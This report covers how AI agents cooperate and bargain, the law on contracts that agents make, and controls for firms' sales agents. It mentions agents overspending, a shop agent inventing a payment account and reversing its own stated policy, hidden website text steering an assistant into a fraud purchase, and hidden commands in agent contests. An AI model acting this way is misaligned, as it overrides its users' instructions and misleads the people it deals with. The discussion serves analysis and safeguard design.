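If the seller delegates, the buyer gets 2 by delegating, 0 by paying directly and 1 by withholding. If the seller acts for himself, she gets the same by delegating as by withholding. So delegating is never worse for her than the other options, and it is better if the seller delegates too.

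The second half of the rule is essential because a mediator that cooperated for anyone who delegated would let a cheat exploit them and get 3.

But delegating is only a weakly better choice. A buyer who is sure that the seller will keep the bicycle gets 1 whether she delegates or not, so she may not bother. A contract with a payment above 1 doesn't have this weakness once it is in force, because cooperation is then better even against a defector. On the other hand, a mediator doesn't need to find out afterwards who cheated or collect money from them, but it does need control over the action. Software can transfer a payment for a user who has delegated, but it can't make a seller pack a bicycle.

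### Programs that read each other

Two agents may not need a third party to make their agreement hold if each can read the other's program before acting. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program equilibrium, players submit programs to act for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program cooperates if its counterpart's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on Tennenholtz's work.

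If both parties submit this program, each gets 2. If one switches to anything else, the programs no longer match, so the other's program defects and the one that switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues extended the idea in 2010 to devices that commit each party to its part of a joint plan and to punishing anyone whose device doesn't do the same.

But two honest programs will defect against each other if one of them has an extra space. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a program by Caspar Oesterheld that tolerates such differences. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates how the counterpart would act against it and does the same. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but at every level there is a chance that one cooperates outright, which ends the chain. If that chance is 5%, the chain lasts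 20 levels on average. A program that always defects against it gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.10, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

Analysing arbitrary code has been much harder. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

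Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of 12% would be far too high for deals of any size. A counterparty could also write code to fool the model reading it, though in a separate test, agents that the researchers told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents.

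Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide what each would do given the text of the other. This is less brittle, since rewording a strategy doesn't turn it into a different one, but the model can misread an honest strategy as hostile.

Reading a counterparty's program helps little unless that program is the one that will act. A seller could show the buyer a cooperative program and run another. If the agent is built on a language model, its behaviour also depends on billions of numbers inside the model and on instructions that the counterparty can't see. The parties could let a small, readable program make the final decision on a server they both trust, but then they need a third party again.

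### What happened when language models used these devices

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain in equilibrium any outcome that is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also needs records that include the partners of past partners. In the proof, everyone follows the better plan until someone departs from it, and then all return to the worse equilibrium.

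In the experiments, six models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players then voted on which to use.

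Scores measure the models' payoffs on a scale where 0 is what they would get if everyone defected and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, an average payoff of 1.8 gives a score of 0.8.

| Device | Average score with all six models equally common | Score after selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated dealing | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
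| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026), suggests that contracts and mediation did best because they are easy to understand. A contract spells out how the payoffs change, and with a mediator, the models only have to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, the models had to interpret a stranger's history, and they did this badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and showing them more of the record made things worse.

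A group often needed only one good proposal, because it could vote down the bad ones. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. In the trust game, this was true of only 50% to 67% of the contracts proposed by most models.

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common, much as users might move to better-performing agents. Without a device, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared. When a device was available, the models that used it badly disappeared instead, and cooperation became nearly universal. This is encouraging, but the simulation included only the six existing models. An agent trained to exploit the mediator or the contracts might have changed the result, and Tewolde lists this possibility as an open question.

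A contract can also bind an agent to a bad deal. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, meaning it earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. A principal should therefore judge an agent by what it earns under its contracts, as well as by whether those contracts hold.

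Universal defection also remains an equilibrium with each of these devices. If an agent expects its counterparty to reject any contract and then defect, it gains nothing by accepting one. The theorem therefore proves only that agents can reach the good outcome.

Finally, enforcement in the experiment was free and perfect. The rules of the game applied every payment, so no one could refuse to pay, and no one disputed what had happened. The experiment therefore shows how well models use a contract that is always enforced, but not how well they would use one that is costly to enforce or open to dispute.

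### When both sides commit to too much

Commitments can also prevent a deal, as the incompatible limits of $62 and $78 did in the bicycle sale. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of something they both want before either can verify what the other has done. In the bicycle sale, each would demand $12 of the $20 gain, and both would get nothing.

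This can happen even if both agents understand the risk. Suppose that two flexible agents split the $20 equally and that a flexible agent gives in to one that has locked in a demand for 60%. Locking in earns $12 against a flexible agent and nothing against another locked one, while staying flexible earns $10 and $8 respectively. Locking in therefore earns more on average if the chance that the other agent has locked in is below 20%.

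More extreme demands make this much worse. If the agents can lock in 90%, giving in yields only $2, so an agent does better on average by locking in unless the other side is more than 80% likely to have done so. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each locks in with 80% probability. Raising the demands from 60% to 90% increases the share of deals that fail from 4% to 64%, and each agent then earns $3.60 on average instead of the $10 it would get from an equal split.

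*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how making commitments turns into a race. An agent that looks only at consequences will give in once it learns that another agent has committed, just as a driver swerves after seeing the oncoming driver throw away the steering wheel. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, even if that means committing before it has had much time to think. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

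Even commitments that sound reasonable can clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently and end up at war. A milder clash could happen in procurement. If a firm's agent must reject any price above last year's, and a supplier's agent must reject any price that doesn't cover this year's higher costs, the firms lose a deal both would have wanted.

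One objection is that people rarely make ruinous threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo replies that software can make drastic commitments just by changing its code, and that an agent may care less about its reputation if it expects few future dealings. He isn't certain the problem is big. His argument concerns very powerful AIs. Although a shopping assistant that wrecks a deal can usually try another seller, it has the same incentive on a smaller scale.

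Threats may be harder to commit to than trades. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the other side often has to help verify a commitment, by inspecting code or paying a third party to do so. A buyer will do this for a seller's promise to deliver, but the target of a threat has no reason to help make it credible. Simple automatic devices don't need this help because anyone can see how they work, so they are well suited to threats, though not to complicated trades.

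### Ways to avoid the clash

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, the agents choose the programs that will bargain for them. During this phase, an agent can bind itself fully or in part, decide whether to learn about the other side's commitments, or spend the time preparing. The second phase begins once both agents know which program the other has chosen. The programs then make their demands and either agree or fall back on whatever they do without a deal.

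An agent has better options than rushing to commit to a number. It can commit early to a general principle, such as treating both sides alike, and fix its demand once it knows more. It can also make its demand conditional on the other side's program. Or it can refuse to learn about the other side's commitments, since an ultimatum it never sees can't influence it. This last tactic is dangerous because both sides may commit at the same time without knowing what the other has committed to.

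Waiting to see what the other side does isn't entirely safe either. If a seller's program can detect that the buyer's agent checked its move before deciding, it can raise its demand, on the assumption that an agent that checks will probably adapt.

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when negotiations fail. Suppose two firms are disputing a $20,000 refund, and each would spend $15,000 on a lawsuit. If a court would award each of them half on average, each would lose an average of $5,000. Their agents could agree beforehand that both firms will accept a forecast of the court's ruling if they deadlock. Each would keep its bargaining position, and together they would save $30,000 in legal costs. DiGiovanni calls the general version a simulated conflict. It is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original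 strategies were.

A fallback for deadlock may encourage both sides to demand more, since failing to agree would no longer hurt them much. A firm should therefore agree to the fallback only if it can check that the other side's demands are no higher than they would have been without it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent will choose a program that allows renegotiation after a clash. Each is then guaranteed at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal that is worst for it. In the refund dispute, that means doing no worse than giving up the whole claim, which is better than losing $5,000 in court. In the bicycle sale, the guarantee adds nothing, because walking away is already no worse than accepting the worst possible price.

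The 2026 model leaves out private information, which often makes bargaining fail. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this with conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals what it knows only if the other side's program will reveal its own information and keep to an agreed plan. If the bicycle's buyer and seller could both prove their limits of $80 and $60 this way, their programs could settle on $70, and such programs would complete every worthwhile sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes traders can lie about their limits.

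The condition protects a party that needs to prove one thing while keeping another private. A supplier might want to show a customer its accounts to prove that its costs have risen, but the accounts also reveal what it charges everyone else. It could safely open them to a program that will use only the cost figures. Since reading a program might itself expose those secrets, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment. The copies inspect each other and report only what the programs allow, and the environment deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out anything more.

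They acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is this transparent. The method also works only for facts that a program can prove. These may include an invoice or a stock level, but not a buyer's true limit, because she can sign a statement giving a lower one.

### Whether agents should care about the other side

Huang and colleagues argue that better rules alone will never be enough, because a contract can depend only on what somebody can observe and verify. In their example, two firms' agents work together on a software project. The contract can require both agents to contribute, but its terms can't depend on how much effort each one makes, so each does the minimum that counts as contributing.

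They prove that in such cases some value is lost under every possible contract. But the theorem assumes that every available contract leaves some situations in which selfish agents won't choose the best joint outcome, so the loss follows almost immediately. The theorem's importance depends on how often real deals fit that assumption.

In their experiments, five models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose a hidden level of effort. With enforced contracts, agents told to be selfish took the cooperative action 82% of the time but reached the best joint outcome only about 40% of the time. They earned 63% as much as agents who had no contract but were told to maximise the group's total payoff. Without hidden effort, the payoff gap was much smaller and not statistically significant.

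Two agents predictably do well together if both are instructed to maximise their joint total, but it is harder to say what happens when only one is. In the bicycle dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its counterparty's by 2. An agent that values its counterparty's gain at more than half its own will therefore always cooperate. Against a selfish agent, it will get 0 and the selfish agent will get 3. Huang and colleagues concede that even a single selfish agent can cause cooperation to collapse.

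Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner object that an agent with access to someone's savings shouldn't give money away without permission, and that one negotiating contracts shouldn't split the difference when it could get a better deal for its principal. Principals who lose money this way will switch to tougher agents, just as selection removed GPT-4o from the population in *CoopEval*.

Concern for others is more robust if it depends on how they behave. In Glass's tournament, one strategy in each pairing decided whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all. A strategy that always shared came eighth out of nine, partly because three of the conditional strategies took everything from it. The strategy that always took everything came last. The winner shared only with those that would share with it, which requires a way to recognise such agents. Huang and colleagues also say that concern for others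 needs some form of certification before it is safe.

A firm can still use a limited version of the idea by instructing its agent to bargain hard over the price and then carry out the agreement in good faith, including the parts that nobody can check. This costs the firm something in each deal, so it will be worthwhile mainly when customers come back.

### Which device suits which deal

Consumers' assistants mostly make small purchases from strangers, who often gain little from one buyer coming back. A penalty clause is of little use if enforcing it costs more than the purchase. Escrow or a reversible card payment works better, because the escrow agent or bank can return the money. Ratings can help the assistant choose a seller, but *CoopEval*'s results suggest giving it a short, clear summary instead of a long history. For purchases that nobody can undo, such as concert tickets, the marketplace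 should transfer the item and the money at the same time.

Supply contracts last longer, and some of their terms are easy to check. If a supplier can earn $5,000 by serving another customer first, a late-delivery penalty of $10,000 should deter it, since the delivery date is easy to prove. But if it can also save $5,000 by using thinner steel, and inspectors catch this one time in ten, the penalty for thin steel would have to exceed $50,000, which the supplier might be unable to pay. Better inspection, payment in stages and the prospect of the next order are more realistic safeguards. These deals also take days or weeks, so the agents can have a person approve any irrevocable demand.

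Trades on an exchange happen too fast for anyone to argue about delivery, and they can rarely be reversed. But a company's shares are interchangeable, and both the shares and the money exist as electronic records. Exchanges can therefore rely on a central body that takes deposits from traders beforehand and completes each trade under fixed rules, even if one side defaults. Programs that read each other's code would also be fast enough, but a trading firm won't show its code to rivals, who could use it to predict its next order.

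## When an agent's deal legally binds its user

Most disputes over an agent's purchase will never reach a judge, but how a judge would likely rule affects who concedes. If an assistant buys a nonrefundable ticket that its user didn't want, the airline has little reason to refund her unless a court or her card company could force it to. A court would first ask whether there was a contract, whose contract it was and whether anyone can undo it, and then ask who bears the loss.

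### Whether programs can make a contract

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and it isn't obvious that either exists when no person knew about the deal. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states, addresses this problem. It calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the resulting terms. Massachusetts's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, also covers a person who deals with a program, provided she has reason to know that her actions will complete the deal.

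Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN law has a similar rule, which also applies in New York. The Act's drafters foresaw software that learns from experience and rewrites its own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition if such software was developed.

These laws remove only the objection that no human took part. Under ordinary contract law, a message is still an offer only if a reasonable reader would think the writer was ready to be bound. The "probably" in "I could probably do $65" suggests the writer was not, unlike "It's yours for $65." A separate command for making offers, like the one Bergemann and colleagues used, avoids this ambiguity.

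### Whose contract it is

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes a program's action according to any procedure the parties agreed on, such as a trading platform's rules, and otherwise to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result doesn't by itself change the attribution.

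When an assistant runs on a provider's servers, it can be unclear who "uses" it. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that point to the person with the strongest link to the action, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Someone who asks for a flight, sets the budget and receives the ticket clearly has the strongest link. She probably still does if her assistant has open discretion and orders headphones she never mentioned, because the rule doesn't require her to know about each step. If the provider had its assistants order free samples to promote a sponsor, the provider would look more like the user.

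UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. A legal agent has to be a person or a company, so software can't be one, and exceeding authority means something different for software than for a human. When an employee spends more than her employer allowed, the employer may escape the deal, unless it led the seller to think she had the authority or it accepts the purchase afterwards. If it does escape, the seller can usually sue the employee for claiming authority she lacked.

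These rules for human agents do not apply to a program. If a user tells her assistant to spend no more than $500 and it spends $700, the law treats the purchase as hers, much as if she had typed the wrong number into an order form. The seller cannot sue the assistant. With a human buyer, a shop that does not know about a private limit can often hold the employer to the deal too. The difference between a program and a human buyer matters more when the seller knew the limit, because the user must then rely on the law of mistake, whereas an employer could simply point out that the buyer had no authority.

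People and companies that run or provide the software can still be legal agents. An employee who runs a firm's AI purchasing agent may exceed her authority by giving it a budget she had no right to spend. A provider might become a user's legal agent if it agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, though it will probably deny this in its terms of service.

### Mistake in trades between programs

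Courts rarely let someone out of a contract just because it was a bad idea, but they are more willing to if one side made a serious mistake and the other side knew. The leading decision on how courts treat such mistakes when programs make the deal for both sides is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market liquid. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that produced those orders, so the program lost access to outside prices. Another trader, B2C2, had written its software to work from the orders already on the exchange. B2C2's designer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders, so that the software would never stop. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

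Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

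Quoine lost on the contract claim. Its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and the court found nothing in them that allowed Quoine to cancel one on its own. The warning on Quoine's website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value" didn't help its case.

Its other defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article from the Singapore Law Review, describes two ways this defence can succeed under Singapore law. If the other side actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. If the other side only ought to have known but also behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside.

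A program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the test is whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer and, if so, whether he was trying to take advantage of that. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* adds that the relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is formed, so someone who learns of an error during that time and leaves the program running can still meet the test.

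B2C2 passed this test. Its designer wanted to keep the software running, and the majority didn't accept that he was setting a trap. They also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any honest trader who saw a price 250 times the market rate would know at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that a court should be able to undo the trades for that reason.

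Mance's approach deals better with obvious errors, while the majority's rule gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand.

The majority's test also depends on B2C2's software being deterministic, which meant that its designer could in principle have worked out every price it would quote. Nobody who trains or instructs a language model can do the same, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts and what that person could have foreseen. Some cases would still be easy, because someone who wins a real contract by using a hidden command like the one in the MIT competition could hardly deny wanting the other side to make a mistake.

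Countries that enact the UNCITRAL model law can include an optional rule, article 8, which doesn't depend on what the programmer knew. If a program does something its user couldn't reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The rule covers surprising output, programming errors and interference by outsiders. It resembles Mance's approach, but the parties can agree otherwise, so Quoine's "irreversible" clause might have overridden it.

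### A chatbot's promise

An agent can also cost its principal money by misinforming a customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, arose after Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied within days, and was refused.

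Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot wrote. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated part of the airline's own website as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, and it hadn't taken reasonable care over the chatbot's statement, which was misleading. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another.

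The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. (Its sums contain two $10 slips, both in the airline's favour, so its own figures support $670.88.)

The tribunal awarded damages for a careless statement and didn't enforce a promise, so the decision doesn't establish that a chatbot's promises bind the company, though it is often read that way. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it relied on, and it gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Reliance on a chatbot's statement also has to be reasonable, so a customer who coaxes a chatbot into offering a new car for $1 would probably get nothing.

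### A nonrefundable fare, against instructions

Suppose a user tells her assistant to book only refundable fares, but it books a nonrefundable one for $600 when a refundable one cost $720. She saves $120 if she takes the flight, but if her plans change, she loses the $600.

She has a contract with the airline. Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, but here her own program made the mistake. If the airline saw only an ordinary order, it had no reason to suspect a mistake, and she will probably lose.

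Her position is much better if the airline received her limit. A mandate requiring a full refund would show that the airline's software sold her something she had ruled out. She would also have a good claim if the airline had labelled the fare refundable but meant a refund in vouchers, which is close to what happened in *Moffatt*. She should first check whether she can still cancel. US rules require airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours on direct bookings made at least a week before departure.

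Article 8 might help her in a country that has enacted it, but only if she couldn't reasonably have expected the error. Assistants come with warnings that they can make mistakes. UNCITRAL says such information may be relevant but isn't necessarily decisive, because users may not understand it.

US card rules distinguish payments made without authority from payments the customer now regrets. A credit card issuer can hold the customer liable for no more than $50 when a use is unauthorised, meaning that the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

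| What happened | Her likely position with the issuer |
|---|---|
| A thief steals her card details and buys himself a ticket | Unauthorised, so she should get her money back |
| She approved the $600 basket without reading the fare conditions | Authorised but unwanted, so she has no fraud claim |
| The assistant bought within the limits the payment system checked, but ignored "refundable only" | Probably authorised, since she gave it the power to pay |
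| The assistant paid $900 although her mandate allowed $700, and nobody checked | A strong argument that the payment was unauthorised |
| Hidden text on a website made the assistant buy gift cards for a fraudster | Unsettled: she gave the assistant access, but a stranger directed it and she got nothing |

Disputing the charge on the ground that the airline didn't deliver as agreed would also fail, because it delivered exactly the ticket it sold.

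**The assistant's provider** is the one party that knew her instruction and whose product failed to follow it. The UNCITRAL model law leaves any claim against the provider to other law, and the provider will usually try to limit such claims in its terms. Her best argument may be negligent misrepresentation, much as Moffatt argued against the airline. She could make it if the assistant told her afterwards "I've booked your refundable fare" and she let the cancellation period pass because she believed it.

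The European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, but they don't cover a purely financial loss such as an unwanted fare. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and they apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

### Who should bear the loss

The law described so far mostly leaves the loss with the user. The argument for this is that she chose to delegate, she gets the benefit, and the seller can't see her private instructions. If sellers had to refund every purchase that an agent got wrong, anyone whose plans changed could claim to have told the agent to book a refundable fare. But the user can't fix the assistant, and it may make the same mistake for thousands of other users.

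The agent's provider can repair the agent, and it sees errors across all its users. Making the provider pay for misunderstandings would give it a reason to fix them. It would also add a cost to services that may earn nothing from a purchase, and users might write vaguer instructions if someone else paid.

When an agent breaks its user's private instructions, the merchant has the least to do with the error, but merchants do control how they describe their goods. A merchant that hides a fee, or calls a fare "refundable" when it refunds only in vouchers, should pay for the losses that confusion causes.

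Economists often recommend placing a loss on the cheapest avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose assistants book the wrong kind of fare once in 1,000 bookings, at an average loss of $400. A million bookings then produce $400,000 in losses. If every user spent a minute checking, at 25 cents' worth of time, the checks would cost $250,000 and, if they caught half the errors, save only $200,000. If the provider could catch nine in ten errors with a $50,000 software check, it would prevent $360,000 in losses, so the provider should pay for this kind of error. But if the user had asked for a flight to "Portland" without naming the state, she could have prevented the error by adding one word. The drawback of this approach is that deciding which kind of error occurred can cost more than the ticket.

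Insurance avoids much of that argument. A charge of 40 cents per booking, plus administrative costs, would cover the losses in this example, and most people would rather pay that than risk losing $400. But insurance prevents errors only if providers with worse assistants pay higher premiums.

A workable compromise is to hold the user to a deal with an innocent seller, but make the assistant's provider compensate her if the assistant broke a recorded instruction. The seller can still rely on the deal, and the record makes it harder for the user to invent an instruction afterwards.

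Firms can settle these questions in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for this purpose. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the European Law Institute hasn't approved. Consumers can rarely negotiate such terms.

### Whether a shop can turn the agent away

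A seller may not want to deal with agents at all. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The case was at first mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised access to computers.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes Amazon's early success in court against Perplexity. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using its agents on Amazon's systems, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed them without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal.

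On August 4, the appeals court threw out the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, so Amazon was unlikely to win its computer-access claims. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling stayed in place in September.

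The decision concerned a preliminary order, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented. The court might rule differently on an assistant that logs in from its provider's own servers. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve agents.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use login details without seeing them. Soon after the block, on September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court.

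The August ruling may make this approach a problem for customers. If the user is the one who enters the shop, she may also be breaking its rules by sending an agent. Amazon would then have a contract claim against her, but cancelling the order or closing her account would be simpler than suing.

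## Running agents that sell and buy for a firm

A firm that uses an agent to deal with customers may have to honour promises the agent makes. This risk is different from the one Amazon wants to avoid, and how serious it is depends on the agent's job.

| Job | What can bind the firm | What the agent could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Any refund or credit it grants; a careless answer can also cost the firm damages, as Air Canada found | Answer from approved policies |
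| Quoting and discounting | Every quote that a customer can accept | Quote within limits that code checks |
| Contacting prospects | Usually nothing, unless the message contains an offer | Write to people who have agreed to hear from the firm |
| Negotiating with suppliers | Price, quantity, payment dates and termination terms | Agree to routine contracts within trade-offs the firm has set |

Contacting prospects rarely creates a contract, but it can still be expensive. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A firm therefore needs people's consent before its agent calls them with a sales pitch, and each person it calls without consent can sue for $500 per call. If an agent makes 10,000 such calls overnight, the firm could owe $5 million.

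The four jobs need separate permissions but not always separate agents. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) advises firms that build on Claude to use one agent for a whole customer conversation, because information gets lost when one agent hands over to another. The firm can still control what the agent does through the software it has to use for each action. For example, an agent might be able to look up an order but have no command for refunding it.

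### Keeping quotes above the floor

Suppose a firm sells an office chair with a list price of $100. The chair costs it $70, and it doesn't want to sell below $80 without a manager's approval. A language model can hold the conversation while ordinary code controls the price:

1. A customer asks for a discount on 50 chairs. The model proposes $85 each and sends this to the pricing program.
2. The program calculates the final price after all discounts, sees that it is above $80, and issues a numbered quote with an expiry date. It also inserts the price into the message, so the model can't mistype it.
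3. The customer asks for $78. The program refuses to issue that quote, and the model offers to pass the request on.
4. A sales manager sees that the firm would make $400 on the order at $78, compared with $750 at $85. She approves or rejects the exception in the firm's own sales system.
5. The program checks the price again when the customer orders, in case the cost or the floor has changed.

The program has to check the final price the customer will pay. A quote of $90 is above the floor, and a 15% discount code may be acceptable for a chair at list price, but together they reduce the price to $76.50. For this reason, Shazal and Koen recommend applying every limit to the result of a change. They also warn that agents retry and rephrase requests far more than people do, so several small discounts could add up to a large one.

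The model doesn't need to be given the $80 floor, and a customer can't trick it into revealing a number it wasn't given. But a customer could still find the floor by asking for one more dollar off until the program rejects the price, so the program should also limit how often the price can fall in one conversation.

### Promises that a price check misses

At $85, the firm makes $15 on each chair. The agent could give all of that away without changing the price.

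| What the agent promises | What happens to the $15 |
|---|---|
| Free next-day delivery, which costs the firm $12 | $3 remains |
| A full refund at any time | If one chair in five comes back and the firm can resell it for only $30, the average profit is $4 |
| 20% off the next order, on top of the price of $85 | The next chair sells for $68, a loss of $2 |
| The same price all year | If the cost rises to $90, each later chair loses $5 |

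To catch these promises, the firm can make the delivery date, refund terms and future discounts separate fields in the quote. The model chooses from approved options, and the program calculates what each combination costs. Shazal and Koen apply a stricter version to fees and legally required disclosures. The model chooses the product, and the firm's software supplies every word.

The model could still make a promise in the conversation that isn't in the quote. The firm can state that only the written quote counts, and use a second program to search outgoing messages for phrases such as "free delivery". Neither measure is complete, because a customer may still claim to have relied on what the agent wrote, and the program can miss unusual wording. Testers should therefore try to get the agent to make extra promises as well as to lower its prices.

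### Project Vend: an agent that ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent that had few of these controls. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit. It chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge.

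The agent lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and some used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would stop issuing codes, then began again within days. It also gave some products away. Its largest loss came from metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid.

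A price floor would have stopped the sales below cost, but Claudius also made mistakes unrelated to discounts. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could see what each item had cost, keep customer records, check suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research costs and delivery times before quoting customers. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

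Anthropic gave Claudius a manager too, an agent called Seymour Cash. Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs it only part. Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Cash used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so a firm shouldn't expect a second copy of its sales agent to replace the human manager who approves exceptions.

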